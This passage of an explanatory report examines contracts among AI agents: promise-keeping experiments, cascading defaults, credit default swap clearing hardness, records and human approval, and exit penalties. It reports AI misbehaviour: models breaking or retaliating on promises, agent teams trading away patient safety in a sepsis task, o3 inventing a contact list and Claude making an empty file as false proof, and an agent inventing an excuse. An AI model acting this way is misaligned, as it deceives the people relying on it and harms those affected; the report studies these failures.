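Two other results bear on cascades. When the other party broke the contract first, the models responded with a breach of their own in at least 89% of games. This is sensible self-defence between two parties, but in a chain it could leave a third party unpaid. The models also rarely wrote in what should happen after a shortfall unless the researchers prompted them to. (Adding such clauses did little to make the contracts easier to keep, however.)

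AI models differ widely in how reliably they keep promises to each other. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of identical models that promised to pay for each other's moves in a board game. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to keep 1% of these promises and Qwen-3-30B failed to keep 94%, though some failures occurred because the agent had run out of chips.

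Enforceable contracts helped in this game only if they were written in code. On boards where each player needed the other, both finished in 79% of games with coded contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with contracts in ordinary language, which another model interpreted. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of moves, and usually too few. But agents with ordinary-language contracts more often assumed they had enough help and stopped making the extra deals they needed to finish. The models were older and smaller than those in the catering study, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

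Firms in a real network would probably use different models, which may interpret promises differently. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Agents Lie* that some models treat an announced plan as binding while others treat it as mere talk. The resulting differences in payoff appeared immediately and lasted all ten rounds. The same model could keep its word every time in one game and almost never in another.

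Agents can also break promises because they are confused about who may cancel them. Under the life cycle described earlier, only the creditor can release a debtor. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) finds that in simulated workplace chats, larger models drop a promise when anyone directly tells them they may, while smaller ones keep promises that the creditor has already released. In the lamp chain, a message from the retailer might lead the carrier's agent to abandon a delivery it owes the parts maker. Telling agents the rule reduced such errors, as did a record of each promise's current state, which agents can keep themselves.

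### Problems that nobody in a team fixes

Several agents within one firm may share the work of keeping its promises. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied how such teams let safety problems through. They asked either a single agent or a team of nine, all using the same Claude model, to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide what to sacrifice.

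Teams of agents sacrificed more of the patients' safety than single agents did. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams with Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, but only about 1 point lower with Claude Sonnet 4.6. But in a second task, a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap.

The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because somebody else could act. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often and so discovered fewer harmful results. When they found one, they were less likely to fix it, often because it lay outside their part of the job. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task but much less of the gap in the recommender task.

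Letting the agents chat as a group or review each other's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was a written safety specification together with a safety lead, an agent that was responsible for the whole program and could change anyone's code.

Those agents shared a goal and had no contracts with each other, so applying the result to obligations takes some guesswork. It applies most naturally inside a firm such as the parts maker, whose three sales agents promised the same switches. One agent there could check every promise, with the authority to block any of them. Independent firms have no such authority over each other's contracts, and an assembler's agent that notices trouble at the carrier has less reason to act than a teammate would.

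### What a closer experiment would look like

None of these experiments includes a chain of contracts. FRAIL's depositors all deal with one bank and owe each other nothing, and the catering contract has only two parties. The results make it plausible that agents would worsen a cascade by pulling out early or responding to a breach with one of their own, but nobody has yet shown one agent's breach causing a second agent to default on its obligations to a third.

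An experiment could test this with the lamp chain. Each firm would have limited cash and its own agent, and the firms would use different models. The agents would negotiate conditional contracts that they could break at a cost, and the researchers would then destroy a shipment at random. They would run each set of contracts twice, once with the agents free to react and once with fixed rules under which everyone pays and delivers whatever they can. The fixed-rule run would show the losses that follow from the contracts alone, and the difference between the runs would show how much the agents' reactions add to or reduce those losses. A third version with human players would show whether agents do worse than people.

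It would also need far more runs than FRAIL's five for each model and condition. Researchers need about 80 runs of each version to reliably distinguish a 20% failure rate from a 40% one.

An easier first step would be to add a third party to the catering contract that Sajja and colleagues used, such as a farm that sells the caterer ingredients on credit. If the customer then withheld its last payment, the caterer's agent would have to decide whether to pay the farm.

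## Can the joint effect of many contracts be computed in advance?

If the contracts are plain debts and every party pays what it can, a computer can quickly work out the clearing payments (the amounts that all parties can actually pay), even for a large network, so no experiment is needed to find the outcome. The calculation becomes harder when what one party owes depends on whether another defaults.

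### Plain debts

The round-by-round procedure described earlier starts by assuming everyone pays, so it finds only the best outcome. When default is costly, a much worse set of payments can be just as consistent.

*Computing Tarski Fixed Points in Financial Networks* (Besting, Hoefer and Huth, 2026) gives a fast method for finding the worst outcome as well. The method adds one party's money at a time and uses equations to calculate directly where it would all end up. Starting with no payments and following each party's money through the network might never finish, because in a ring the amounts can keep shrinking without reaching zero. If default costs nothing, the method takes at most two steps per party, and an extended version handles default costs.

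The worst outcome may be a more realistic forecast than the best one. Besting and colleagues point out that it results when parties pass on money only as they receive it, and that no central body is likely to impose the best outcome in a crisis. Agents paying from their own wallets would probably behave in much the same way.

### A network with no answer

In a credit default swap, a writer promises to pay a holder if a third party, called the reference, defaults. In the notation for commitments, this is C(writer, holder, *reference defaults*, *payment made*). The payment is proportional to the share of its debts that the reference fails to pay. A swap of 60 pays 60 if the reference pays none of its debts, and 15 if it pays three quarters of them. The holder does not need to have lent the reference anything.

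Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston (2020), in *Default Ambiguity: Credit Default Swaps Create New Systemic Risks in Financial Networks*, show that a single swap among four banks can leave the clearing rule without a solution. Call the banks Ash, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood (the amounts here are ten times the original ones):

- Ash owes Dogwood 10.
- Birch owes Ash 20.
- Cedar has written Birch a swap of 60 on Ash.

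Cedar has plenty of money, Ash and Birch have none of their own, and a bank that defaults loses half of whatever it receives.

If Ash pays Dogwood in full, the swap pays nothing, so Birch can't pay Ash and Ash can't pay Dogwood, which is a contradiction. If Ash defaults, it must have received less than 10, and it loses half of that, so it pays Dogwood less than 5. Cedar therefore owes Birch more than 30, Birch pays Ash the full 20, and Ash can easily pay Dogwood, which contradicts the assumption that Ash defaults.

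In effect, Ash holds a swap on itself, with Birch in between. This could result from sensible decisions. Birch might have borrowed from Ash and later bet on Ash's default, before a shock wiped out both banks' money. None of the banks would notice a problem from its own books. A map of who owes whom also looks harmless, because it runs in a straight line from Cedar to Birch to Ash to Dogwood. The circle appears only if we add an arrow showing that Birch's income depends on what happens to Ash.

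Schuldenzucker and colleagues also prove that a solution always exists if default costs nothing. In this example, Ash would then pay Dogwood about 8.6, the swap would pay Birch about 8.6, and Birch would pass that on to Ash. Default costs rule out this outcome because Ash would lose half of the money if it defaulted.

Even without default costs, the round-by-round procedure doesn't find the solution. If everyone pays, the swap is worth nothing, so Birch stops paying. Then Ash stops paying, which makes the swap pay out. Birch can then pay again, and then so can Ash, which returns the calculation to its starting point after four rounds.

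### A network with two answers

Suppose instead that Ash and Birch each owe Dogwood 10, and that each holds a swap of 20 on the other, written by Cedar. If Ash pays nothing, Birch receives 20, pays its debt and keeps 10. Ash can't pay because Birch hasn't defaulted, so Ash's swap pays nothing. It is equally consistent for Birch to default and Ash to pay. If defaulters lose half of what they receive, these are the only two solutions, and no bankruptcy rule determines which bank should fail.

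Someone has to choose, and the choice is worth 10 to one bank's owners. In practice, committees that include the most active dealers decide whether a default has triggered a swap. Ash, Birch and Cedar could all have seats on such a committee. Ash would have an incentive to argue that Birch has defaulted. If it persuaded the others, the swap would pay Ash, Birch would receive nothing, and the claim would turn out to be true.

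Settling the contracts one at a time always produces a result, but it depends on the order. In the example with no solution, if Ash's debt is settled first, Ash ends up with 20 and Birch with 40. If Birch's debt is settled first, Ash ends up with nothing and Birch with 60. Agents that pay bills as they arrive would settle contracts one at a time, so a delay of a few seconds could determine which firm fails.

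Papp and Wattenhofer note that separate copies of such a pair can each have either of two outcomes, so the number of combined outcomes grows quickly. Ten copies, containing forty banks in total, have at least 1,024 outcomes that differ in who defaults. If default costs nothing, the banks' owners get the same total in every outcome, so which outcome is chosen only affects how that total is divided.

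### How hard the calculation is

Schuldenzucker and colleagues proved that if default has a cost, deciding whether a network with swaps has a solution is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are the hardest of the problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, as it can with a large sudoku. A fast method for solving one of them would give a fast method for all, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

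Their proof builds logic circuits out of banks. Suppose a bank owes 10, has no money and holds a swap of 20 on each of two other banks. If either of those banks pays nothing, the first bank can pay its debt. If both pay in full, it can't pay anything. The first bank therefore behaves like a NAND gate, and NAND gates alone are enough to build any digital circuit, so a network of banks can represent any logical puzzle. The proof then attaches a contradiction like Ash's to the circuit's output, so that the payments have a solution only if the puzzle does.

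If default costs nothing, a solution exists, but we still have to find it. Exact solutions can involve irrational numbers, which no computer can write out in full, so the practical task is to find an approximate one. Schuldenzucker and colleagues proved that this task is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have an answer, though finding it may be hard. It includes the search for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game from which no player gains by departing alone. No fast method is known for any PPAD-complete problem. Finding only which banks default, and not how much they pay, is no easier.

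Even a rough answer can be hard to find. The usual measure of error compares the share of its debts that each bank pays with the share it should pay under the clearing rule, given everyone else's payments. An error of 0.5 is trivial to achieve by having every bank pay half, except those that are certain to be able to pay. The original proof covered only some tiny, unspecified error, which might not bother a regulator. Dohn, Hansen and Klinkby (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for the Clearing Problem in Financial Networks*, proved that the problem is still hard at an error of about 0.101, or ten percentage points for each bank, up from 0.048 in earlier work.

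*Approximate clearing in financial networks with credit default swaps* (Čertík, 2026) has since closed most of the remaining gap. The problem is hard at any error below about 0.253, and there is a fast method for errors above about 0.283. An estimate that may be off by 28 percentage points is of little use to anyone deciding which bank to rescue. Dohn and colleagues also required that any bank with clearly more than it owes pays in full. Čertík proved that with this sensible condition added, the problem is hard at every error below 1.

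Payments with a small error by this measure can also be far from any exact solution. Suppose Ash and Birch each hold a swap of 10.1 on the other, each owe 10, and default costs nothing. Payments of 3 and 7 have a small error, since the clearing rule would change them only to 3.03 and 7.07. But the only exact solutions are 0 and 10, 10 and 0, and about 5.02 each, so both payments are more than 1.9 away from their values in any exact solution. Ioannidis, de Keijzer and Ventre (2021), in *Strong Approximations and Irrationality in Financial Networks with Financial Derivatives*, warn that such errors could change the size of a bailout or even whether a bank seems to need one. They prove that getting close to an exact solution is at least as hard as the PPAD-complete version, and it is probably harder.

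### Bets on somebody else's trouble

Schuldenzucker and colleagues then looked for the cause of the difficulty. They ruled out the risk that a swap's writer fails to pay, because the problem remains hard even if a government guarantees every payment. Routing all swaps through a well-funded central institution doesn't help, for the same reason.

The cause is what traders call naked swaps. A swap is covered if the reference owes the holder at least as much as the holder has insured. For example, suppose Birch has lent Ash 10 and holds a swap of 10 on Ash. If Ash pays only 4, the swap pays the other 6. Birch gets 10 whether or not Ash defaults, so it has nothing to gain from a default. A swap is naked if the reference owes the holder less than the insured amount, or nothing at all, so the holder can profit when the reference fails.

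If all swaps are covered, lowering one bank's payment never raises another's, so the round-by-round procedure works again. In a network of 100 banks, it needs at most 10,000 rounds to find every payment to within one percentage point, which is easy for a computer. Naked swaps cause trouble only when they are part of a circle of dependence, as with Ash and Birch.

The European Union has banned naked swaps on government debt since its debt crisis, though for reasons unrelated to computation. Extending the ban to all naked swaps would remove the computational problem, but it would also affect much of the market. Schuldenzucker and colleagues quote a former New York insurance superintendent's estimate that 80% of outstanding swaps were naked. Ioannidis and colleagues support a ban and also suggest monitoring networks for circles that contain swaps.

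### The same clause between agents

No study has looked for such clauses in contracts between AI agents, so this part is inference. Suppose an insurer's agent promises the retailer in the lamp chain, "I will pay you if the parts maker fails to deliver to the assembler." This has the same form as a swap:

C(insurer, retailer, *parts maker fails to deliver*, *payment made*)

The retailer has good reason to want this protection, since it loses sales if the parts don't arrive. But the parts maker owes the retailer nothing, so the clause is naked. In a supply chain, sensible insurance against trouble two links away will often look like a bet. Schuldenzucker and colleagues recognise a similar problem among banks, where a naked swap may protect a bank against trouble at a firm closely tied to one of the bank's debtors.

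The retailer's clause is harmless as long as it isn't part of a circle. But suppose the assembler owes the parts maker for an earlier order and has no cash. The assembler's agent holds a clause that pays if the parts maker fails to deliver to a rival lamp maker, and the parts maker can't fill the rival's order until the assembler pays. If the rival gets its parts, the clause pays nothing, so the assembler can't pay and the parts maker can't have filled the order. If the rival doesn't get its parts, the clause pays, so the assembler can pay and the parts maker can fill the order. This is the same contradiction as with Ash and Birch, and each agent could have signed its part without seeing the rest.

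A clause that pays a fixed sum for any failure could be worse than a swap. Without default costs, a solution is guaranteed because a swap's payment shrinks gradually as the reference pays more. If Cedar owed Birch a flat 20 whenever Ash fell short by any amount, the contradiction would return even without default costs. Late-delivery clauses often work like this, because a shipment either arrives by the deadline or doesn't.

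A clause can cause trouble without mentioning failure. A firm that owes somebody a bonus if a third firm delivers is better off if the third firm doesn't. Schuldenzucker and colleagues expect similar problems with other contracts that let one party profit from another's distress, such as some options on bonds.

For plain debts, at least, each agent could help prevent the problem without seeing the whole network. A firm knows what a reference owes it, so its agent can tell whether a proposed clause would be naked. If every agent refused such clauses, the payments would remain easy to calculate, but the retailer would have to give up its insurance.

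### Why ordinary networks may be easier

These worst-case hardness results imply that any method is probably slow on some networks, but not that it is slow on the networks firms actually form. The proofs use networks designed to act as logic circuits, and firms don't sign contracts for that purpose. Schuldenzucker and colleagues hope that fast methods exist for networks with few naked swaps or few references, and they point to earlier work in which standard optimisation software did well.

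The number of firms that agents' contracts refer to could matter a great deal. If the clauses refer to only ten firms' deliveries, each of which succeeds or fails, there are 1,024 combinations of outcomes, and a computer might try them all. With fifty firms, there are about a quadrillion.

However, the joint effect may be hard to compute in real networks too. The networks in the proofs are quite simple apart from their swaps. They have no long chains of debt and no circular debts, so a regulator who looked only at the debts would see nothing unusual.

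The timing of payments gives a better reason for hope. The proofs assume that all contracts settle at once, and Schuldenzucker and colleagues say the results probably don't carry over when debts and swaps fall due at different times, as agents' contracts usually would. In a model by Banerjee and Feinstein, which Schuldenzucker and colleagues describe elsewhere, a swap pays out one round after the default that triggers it, and a solution always exists. But the swap's holder may go bankrupt while waiting for the payment. In the assembler's case, the parts maker would miss the rival's deadline, and the money that could have prevented this would arrive just afterwards.

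### What a stress test can show

In a stress test, a regulator assumes some shock, such as a fall in house prices, and calculates which banks would default. The European Central Bank's framework solves a version of the clearing problem 20,000 times, each time with different random losses, to estimate how likely contagion is and how much it would cost. This works for plain debts, but with naked swaps included, a test could end without a result, or return one of several outcomes with no sign that the others exist.

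Simulations can also compare rules. In *Systemic Risk Management in Financial Networks with Credit Default Swaps*, Leduc, Poledna and Thurner (2017) simulated a market where a regulator adds a surcharge to swaps that increase systemic risk. The surcharge made the simulated banks more resilient to cascades of insolvency. This is useful evidence about the surcharge, but the model includes only covered swaps, as Schuldenzucker and colleagues point out, so it leaves out the hard cases.

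A simulation that settles contracts one at a time will always finish, but its result may depend on an order that the programmer picked for convenience. Running the same shock in several orders would reveal some of these cases. If none of 20,000 random scenarios produces a collapse, the true chance could still be about 1 in 6,700 per scenario, and that figure assumes the scenarios resemble what will actually happen. A calculation based on the contracts alone will also miss the effects of agents pulling out early or breaking contracts in response to a default.

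All of these methods need a full list of contracts, including the third parties that they mention, and no single firm has one. Ash may not even know that Cedar and Birch have a contract that mentions it. Missing data can paralyse a network of plain debts as well. Joseph Stiglitz, the World Bank's chief economist during the East Asian crisis of the late 1990s, recalls that nobody could tell which firms were bankrupt, because that depended on whether other firms would pay them. By his account, the confusion took years to resolve. If those were mostly plain debts, as his description suggests, anyone with the full list could have done the calculation easily.

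## What can the people responsible see and understand?

Most managers will never have a full list of the contracts around them, and one they couldn't follow would be no use to them. Whoever runs the assembler in the lamp chain might ask whether the firm's contract with the retailer is a good deal, whether the firm can keep everything its agents have promised, or whether problems at a company it has never dealt with could affect it. The table shows which record they would need for each question.

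| Question | Record that would answer it | Who can compile it |
|---|---|---|
| Is this contract what I wanted? | The contract, the agent's instructions and the prices of similar deals | The firm, if it can find similar deals |
| Can we keep all our agents' promises? | One list of open promises, set against the firm's stock and cash | The firm |
| Can trouble beyond our direct partners reach us? | The contracts of the partners' partners, and so on outwards | Nobody, unless firms or a regulator pool their records |

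### One deal at a time

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives some idea of how well people judge single deals. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude models trade their belongings for them. Each employee had a $100 budget and an interview of less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell. The agents then haggled with each other without human approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees handed over the goods.

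Anthropic also ran three copies of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying it. The median price was $12, so these differences are noticeable. In one case, a broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did.

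The people who got worse deals mostly didn't notice. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was even, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

This isn't surprising, because $38 for a broken bicycle looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know that the buyer would have paid $65. A person who checks single deals can catch a price that breaks their instructions, but to notice a merely poor price they need something to compare it with, such as a quote from another agent. People might also look harder when more than a few dollars are at stake.

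Anthropic reports no deals that depended on other deals, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice when several reasonable contracts add up to a bad position. In one case that hints at the problem, an employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already had. The price may have been fair, but the agent had no record of what he owned.

### When nobody can see past their own partners

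Sound firms may pull back from trading if they can't tell how close they are to a failing firm. Caballero and Simsek (2013), in *Fire Sales in a Model of Complexity*, imagine banks in a ring, where each has lent money to the next. A bank knows which bank owes it money, but not which bank owes money to its debtor. One bank then suffers an unexpected loss, and the others learn which one it is. Each must either carry on as normal, which includes buying assets that other banks need to sell, or sell its own assets and hoard cash.

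Suppose, for illustration, that there are 20 banks, each with 0.4 in cash and assets worth 0.6. Each can absorb a loss of 1 if its assets sell for their full value. If all the banks sell at once, only outsiders are left to buy. They pay half price, so each bank can absorb only 0.7.

| Unexpected loss | If every bank knows the whole ring | If each bank knows only its own debtor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1 fails, 2 hoard cash | The same |
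| 1.8 | 1 fails, 2 hoard cash | Either the same, or 2 fail and all 20 hoard cash |
| 2.5 | 2 fail, 3 hoard cash | 3 fail, all 20 hoard cash |

The banks that fail are among those that hoard cash. When the loss is 2.5 and everyone knows how the ring is connected, the bank hit by the loss absorbs 1, its creditor absorbs 1, and that bank's creditor absorbs the remaining 0.5. The other 17 banks know they are safe, so they buy whatever those three have to sell.

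Without that knowledge, only the stricken bank and its direct creditor can tell how far they are from the original loss. Any other bank might be two steps away, where the loss would still reach it, so it prepares as if it were. All 20 banks sell assets, the price halves, and a third bank fails. The loss never reaches 16 of the banks that hoarded cash.

When the loss is 1.8, the outcome depends on expectations. If assets keep their full value, the loss stops at the second bank and the rest have nothing to fear. If fear makes everyone sell and the price halves, the loss reaches the third bank and the fear proves justified.

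If each bank also knew who owed money to its debtor, the panic would start only when the loss exceeded what three banks could absorb, rather than two. But adding links to the network can make it harder for each bank to learn enough, because a bank with more partners has more accounts to check.

In the model, banks plan for the worst case they consider possible, although Caballero and Simsek say ordinary dislike of risk would be enough. They also point to the second half of 2007, when the average cost of insuring against a bank's default rose while the differences in that cost between large banks shrank. The Bank for International Settlements suggested at the time that investors might be unable to tell which banks were exposed.

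Firms that trade goods would pull back in other ways, such as refusing orders or demanding payment in advance. If a carrier collapses and an assembler's agent can't tell whether its parts maker uses that carrier, the agent might do both. Agents could perhaps ask each other about such links fast enough to prevent a panic. But they could also withdraw before anyone asked, as many of the simulated depositors did in Fu and colleagues' experiments.

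### The maps regulators built after 2008

After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 governments decided to map privately agreed derivatives, the part of the financial network that includes credit default swaps. Parties report these contracts to databases called trade repositories. The reports use a legal entity identifier, a code meant to identify a firm the same way everywhere, and other codes for the transaction and the type of product.

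The result is enormous. According to ESMA's *2025 Report on Quality and Use of Data* (2026), 184,000 parties reported to the repositories in the European Union in 2025, with an average of 35.6 million positions open at a time. (ESMA is the EU's financial markets regulator.)

When both parties report a contract, the two reports should match. In 2020, about 47% of open derivatives in the EU had no matching report from the other side, according to ESMA figures published by A-Team Insight. That share has since fallen significantly. But for loans of securities and loans secured by securities, the share was 35% at the end of 2024 (S&P Global, 2025), and ESMA still considers the gaps in those reports too large.

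Many firms would like only one side of a contract to have to report it, according to the Derivatives Service Bureau's *Streamlining post-2008-crisis financial reporting*. That would save money but remove the second report, which now exposes mistakes.

Combining databases across countries has also been slow. In FSB (2014), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, called for common codes, common data definitions and changes to the law. The next year it found widespread legal barriers to complete reporting, and its members agreed to remove legal obstacles to regulators' access by June 2018 (CMS, *FSB OTC derivatives reports*, 2015). About eight years into the effort, DTCC, an American company that runs repositories, said substantial work remained on consistency, aggregation and access (Finextra, *DTCC laments lack of coordination on OTC derivatives trade repositories*).

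Even a perfect map of this kind would not directly calm the banks in Caballero and Simsek's ring, because regulators would have the map and the banks wouldn't. A regulator would have to tell the sound banks they were safe, and that might reveal which ones weren't. And if some contracts pay out when a third party defaults, the regulator might be unable to compute which banks were safe.

Agents could make reporting much easier by filing each contract in a standard format as they sign it. But Reid and colleagues give an example of a shared format that hides a misunderstanding. Two agents agree on a coffee order with the quantity "18" and the delivery date "03-07-2026". The buyer's agent takes this to mean 18 bags on 7 March, and the supplier's agent takes it to mean 18 crates on 3 July. If both agents filed reports, the reports would match despite the misunderstanding.

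### Records and checks for agents

**Identifiers** would give each running agent a lasting code tied to a named owner. This is easy within one firm, but on the open internet nobody can make everyone take part. Reid and colleagues cite the case of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people. A firm that thinks it has five independent suppliers could be dealing with five agents that have the same owner. And a firm that can identify who owes something still can't tell from the identifier what they owe.

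**Action logs** record what each agent did, including the messages it sent. After a failure, investigators need to combine the logs of several firms. Reid and colleagues suggest that each firm sign its own logs so that nobody can change them later without being detected. The signature commits the firm to its account of events but doesn't prove that the account is true.

Even complete logs can be unreadable, because the reasoning behind one contract may be scattered across several agents' conversations and a person would have to piece it together. Software can search and summarise the logs, but a false entry can still mislead everyone who relies on it.

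In a public experiment in mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Claude created an empty file with a fitting name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days looking for it while people told them it wasn't real. An ordinary log could have recorded all this accurately, but labeling the file with who created it and on what evidence, as Reid and colleagues recommend, would have helped more.

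**A register of open commitments** would list only what is still owed, on what condition, by when, and who can release the debtor. It would need updating after every amendment. The logs may contain the same information, but a reader would have to work out which promises the firm had already kept and which had expired. The parts maker's three sales agents had no single record of this kind.

Such registers appear to be untested between firms, and the main obstacle is confidentiality. If the parts maker opened its register to customers, each would learn who else was bidding for a building project and how many switches they needed. Reid and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that offer a partial solution by letting an agent prove a claim such as "sufficient funds" without revealing the balance. The parts maker's agent might likewise prove that 60 switches were unreserved without naming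 any customers.

A customer who asked for this proof every hour could still work out when a rival had placed an order. The proof would also cover only what was in the register, so it would miss any promise the parts maker had left out. Someone would have to audit the register against the contracts.

**Human approval** above a threshold is the most familiar safeguard, and its best-known weakness is that reviewers get tired. If a firm's agents propose 1,000 contracts a day, one person reviewing them all in eight hours has about 29 seconds for each. Reid and colleagues note that reviewers this overloaded come to trust the software too much and approve requests by reflex. They suggest limiting each reviewer's load, slowing the agents down when requests exceed that limit, and including some contracts known to be bad to test whether reviewers catch them.

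A higher threshold shortens the queue, but small contracts can add up unnoticed. If agents need approval only above $1,000, they can commit the firm to $50,000 through a thousand contracts of $50 without asking anyone. Applying the threshold to the total the firm could owe would be safer, but software can calculate that total only if the firm has a register.

Approvals can also go out of date. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, a buyer authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. A few days into the negotiation, the buyer realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal for more than the buyer now allows.

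Checking again just before signing would prevent this. A cooling-off period would give people time to catch other mistakes, but in a chain the delays add up. If four contracts each take a day to become final, and each firm waits for the previous contract, the last one isn't final until the end of the fourth day. By then, a condition elsewhere in the chain may have expired.

### A summary that someone can read

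A useful summary would describe what could happen to the firm, rather than list its contracts. Suppose the assembler in the lamp chain has promised the retailer its lamps unconditionally, while the parts maker's promise still depends on somebody booking a carrier. The assembler's manager might see this on Tuesday morning:

| | |
|---|---|
| We must | Deliver 200 lamps to the retailer by noon on Friday, whatever happens |
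| We are relying on | Parts arriving by Thursday, but the parts maker need not ship until somebody books a carrier, and nobody has |
| If the parts don't come | We owe the retailer $2,000 and may have no claim against anyone |
| Most we could owe on all our contracts | $5,000, and we have $3,500 in cash |
| We can't see | Whether the parts maker has promised the same parts to others |
| Who can release us | Only the retailer |
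| To decide today | Book a carrier ourselves, or ask the retailer to accept a condition |

The manager can see at once that the firm has made an unconditional promise while relying on a conditional one, which neither contract shows on its own. The summary gives the most the firm could owe because an average can be falsely reassuring, as it was for the parts maker's switches. The manager can use the row on what the firm can't see to decide what to ask the parts maker.

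Software should use fixed rules to fill in the figures and conditions from the register, and link each row to the clause it comes from. An agent that writes a summary freely may make things up. In Project Deal, for instance, one agent excused a slow reply by describing a house move that never happened.

Firms can test whether people understand such a summary. Reid and colleagues propose asking reviewers to reconstruct how a finished piece of work came about, then measuring how accurately and quickly they do it. The assembler could similarly ask its manager what the firm would owe if the carrier lost the parts. If managers often got this wrong, the firm could simplify the summary or let its agents sign fewer kinds of contract.

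## How can one party change or leave a contract without harming the rest?

The assembler's manager may read Tuesday's summary and decide that the firm should never have promised the lamps. Only the retailer can release the firm from the contract, and the retailer has no reason to do so for nothing. The two firms could have avoided this problem by including a price for leaving in the original contract.

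### Paying to leave

*Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) analyses contracts that set an exit penalty for each party. Either party can leave for any reason by paying its penalty to the other. Sandholm and Lesser had proposed the idea five years earlier, in *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol*, as a way for software agents to respond to events that occur after signing.

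Conditional promises also allow for later events, but the parties have to list the events in advance. There may be too many combinations to list, and if only one party can observe an event, that party may lie about it. An exit penalty avoids both problems because a party that leaves doesn't have to give a reason.

It can also make a deal possible where no fixed price would. Sandholm and Lesser prove this with an example that fits an assembler and a carrier. If they sign nothing, the assembler will later find another carrier at a price from 0 to 100, and the carrier will find another job that pays from 0 to 110, with every amount in each range equally likely. By waiting, the assembler expects to pay 50 and the carrier expects to earn 55, so no binding price suits both.

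Now let them agree on a price of 52.5, with an exit penalty of 30 for the assembler and 20 for the carrier.

| | No contract | Contract with exit penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Assembler pays, on average | 50 | 45.8 |
| Carrier earns, on average | 55 | 61.7 |

These averages include the penalties. Both sides gain because the contract protects them if later offers are poor but still lets them leave for a very good one. A contract with exit penalties can also match any binding contract, as long as outside offers have some limit, because a high enough penalty stops anyone from leaving.

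The example assumes that each side knows the range of offers the other might get. The proof also covers only the two parties, not anyone who relies on them.

### Why each side waits for the other to leave

In the example, the carrier has to decide first. If it were sure that the assembler would stay, it would leave for any job that paid more than 72.5, which is the contract price plus its penalty. But there is a 22.5% chance that the assembler will leave, in which case the carrier would be free, owe no penalty and collect 30. The carrier therefore stays unless another job pays at least 87.

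So a carrier with an offer of 80 stays, even though it would do better by leaving if the assembler stays. Together, the two firms earn about 1.9 less on average than they would if the carrier left for any offer above 72.5. Both are still better off than with no contract.

If neither party knows what the other has decided, each has a reason not to leave, and a contract can survive even though each would gain by paying to end it. Without a fixed order, each also wants to announce its decision last, because a party that hears the other is leaving can say it had always meant to stay and collect the penalty. Sandholm and Lesser suggest that both parties encrypt their decisions and release the keys only after both messages have arrived.

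### The firm in the middle

Suppose A supplies B, and B has promised to supply C. A leaves its contract with B and pays B the agreed penalty of 5. B can no longer supply C and owes C 12, so B loses 7.

Whether A's exit is wasteful depends on how much more A can earn elsewhere. Suppose another customer offers A 8 more. A gains 3 after paying its penalty of 5. B receives that 5 but owes C 12, so it loses 7. If the 12 exactly covers C's loss, C breaks even and the three firms together lose 4. With a penalty of 12, A would have stayed. If the other customer had offered 20 more, A could have paid the 12 and kept 8, and neither B nor C would have lost anything. A's penalty should therefore cover what its exit costs B, including what B owes C.

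That is hard to arrange if B signs with A first and finds C later. A would probably also want a better price in return for a higher penalty. B could instead protect itself by agreeing with C that B may leave their contract by paying 5. If A then leaves, B breaks even, but C loses 7.

B's other option is to find a new supplier. If one charges 4 more than A did, B can pay the difference out of the penalty and keep 1, and C gets its goods. An exit therefore does the least harm when the party leaving is easy to replace. If B can neither replace A nor afford the 7, it defaults.

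Sandholm and Lesser recognise that in a web of contracts, one party's exit can make it worthwhile for another to leave a different contract, which can lead to further exits. *Algorithms for Optimizing Leveled Commitment Contracts* (Sandholm et al., 1999) gives methods for calculating the best price and exit penalties, and extends them to contracts with more than two parties. A, B and C could in principle sign one contract and set all the penalties together, but they would all need to know about each other when they signed.

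If leaving a contract is cheap, agents may also be encouraged to promise too much. Sandholm and Lesser count it as an advantage that an agent can save time by making a new promise without checking whether it can keep them all, because it can pay to leave some later. But the parts maker whose three sales agents promised the same switches could then drop a customer, who might already have promised the finished product to somebody else.

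### Endless leaving and returning

Three firms, X, Y and Z, each want one partner. X prefers Y to Z, Y prefers Z to X, and Z prefers X to Y. A firm earns 10 with its preferred partner, 8 with the other and nothing alone. X and Y sign a contract. Y then leaves X for Z, Z leaves Y for X, and X leaves Z for Y, which restores the original contract. Each firm gained 2 by leaving, so an exit penalty of 1 wouldn't stop the cycle from repeating.

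A market could cancel an old offer once somebody has left the resulting contract, but it is hard to stop firms from writing a new contract with the same content. A penalty that rises with time works better, provided that all contracts use the same clock. If the penalty starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.5 each day, it reaches 2 on the fourth day, and from then on nobody gains by leaving. If each contract has its own clock, every new contract starts with a low penalty, so the three firms can keep switching contracts forever, as long as they make each switch within three days.

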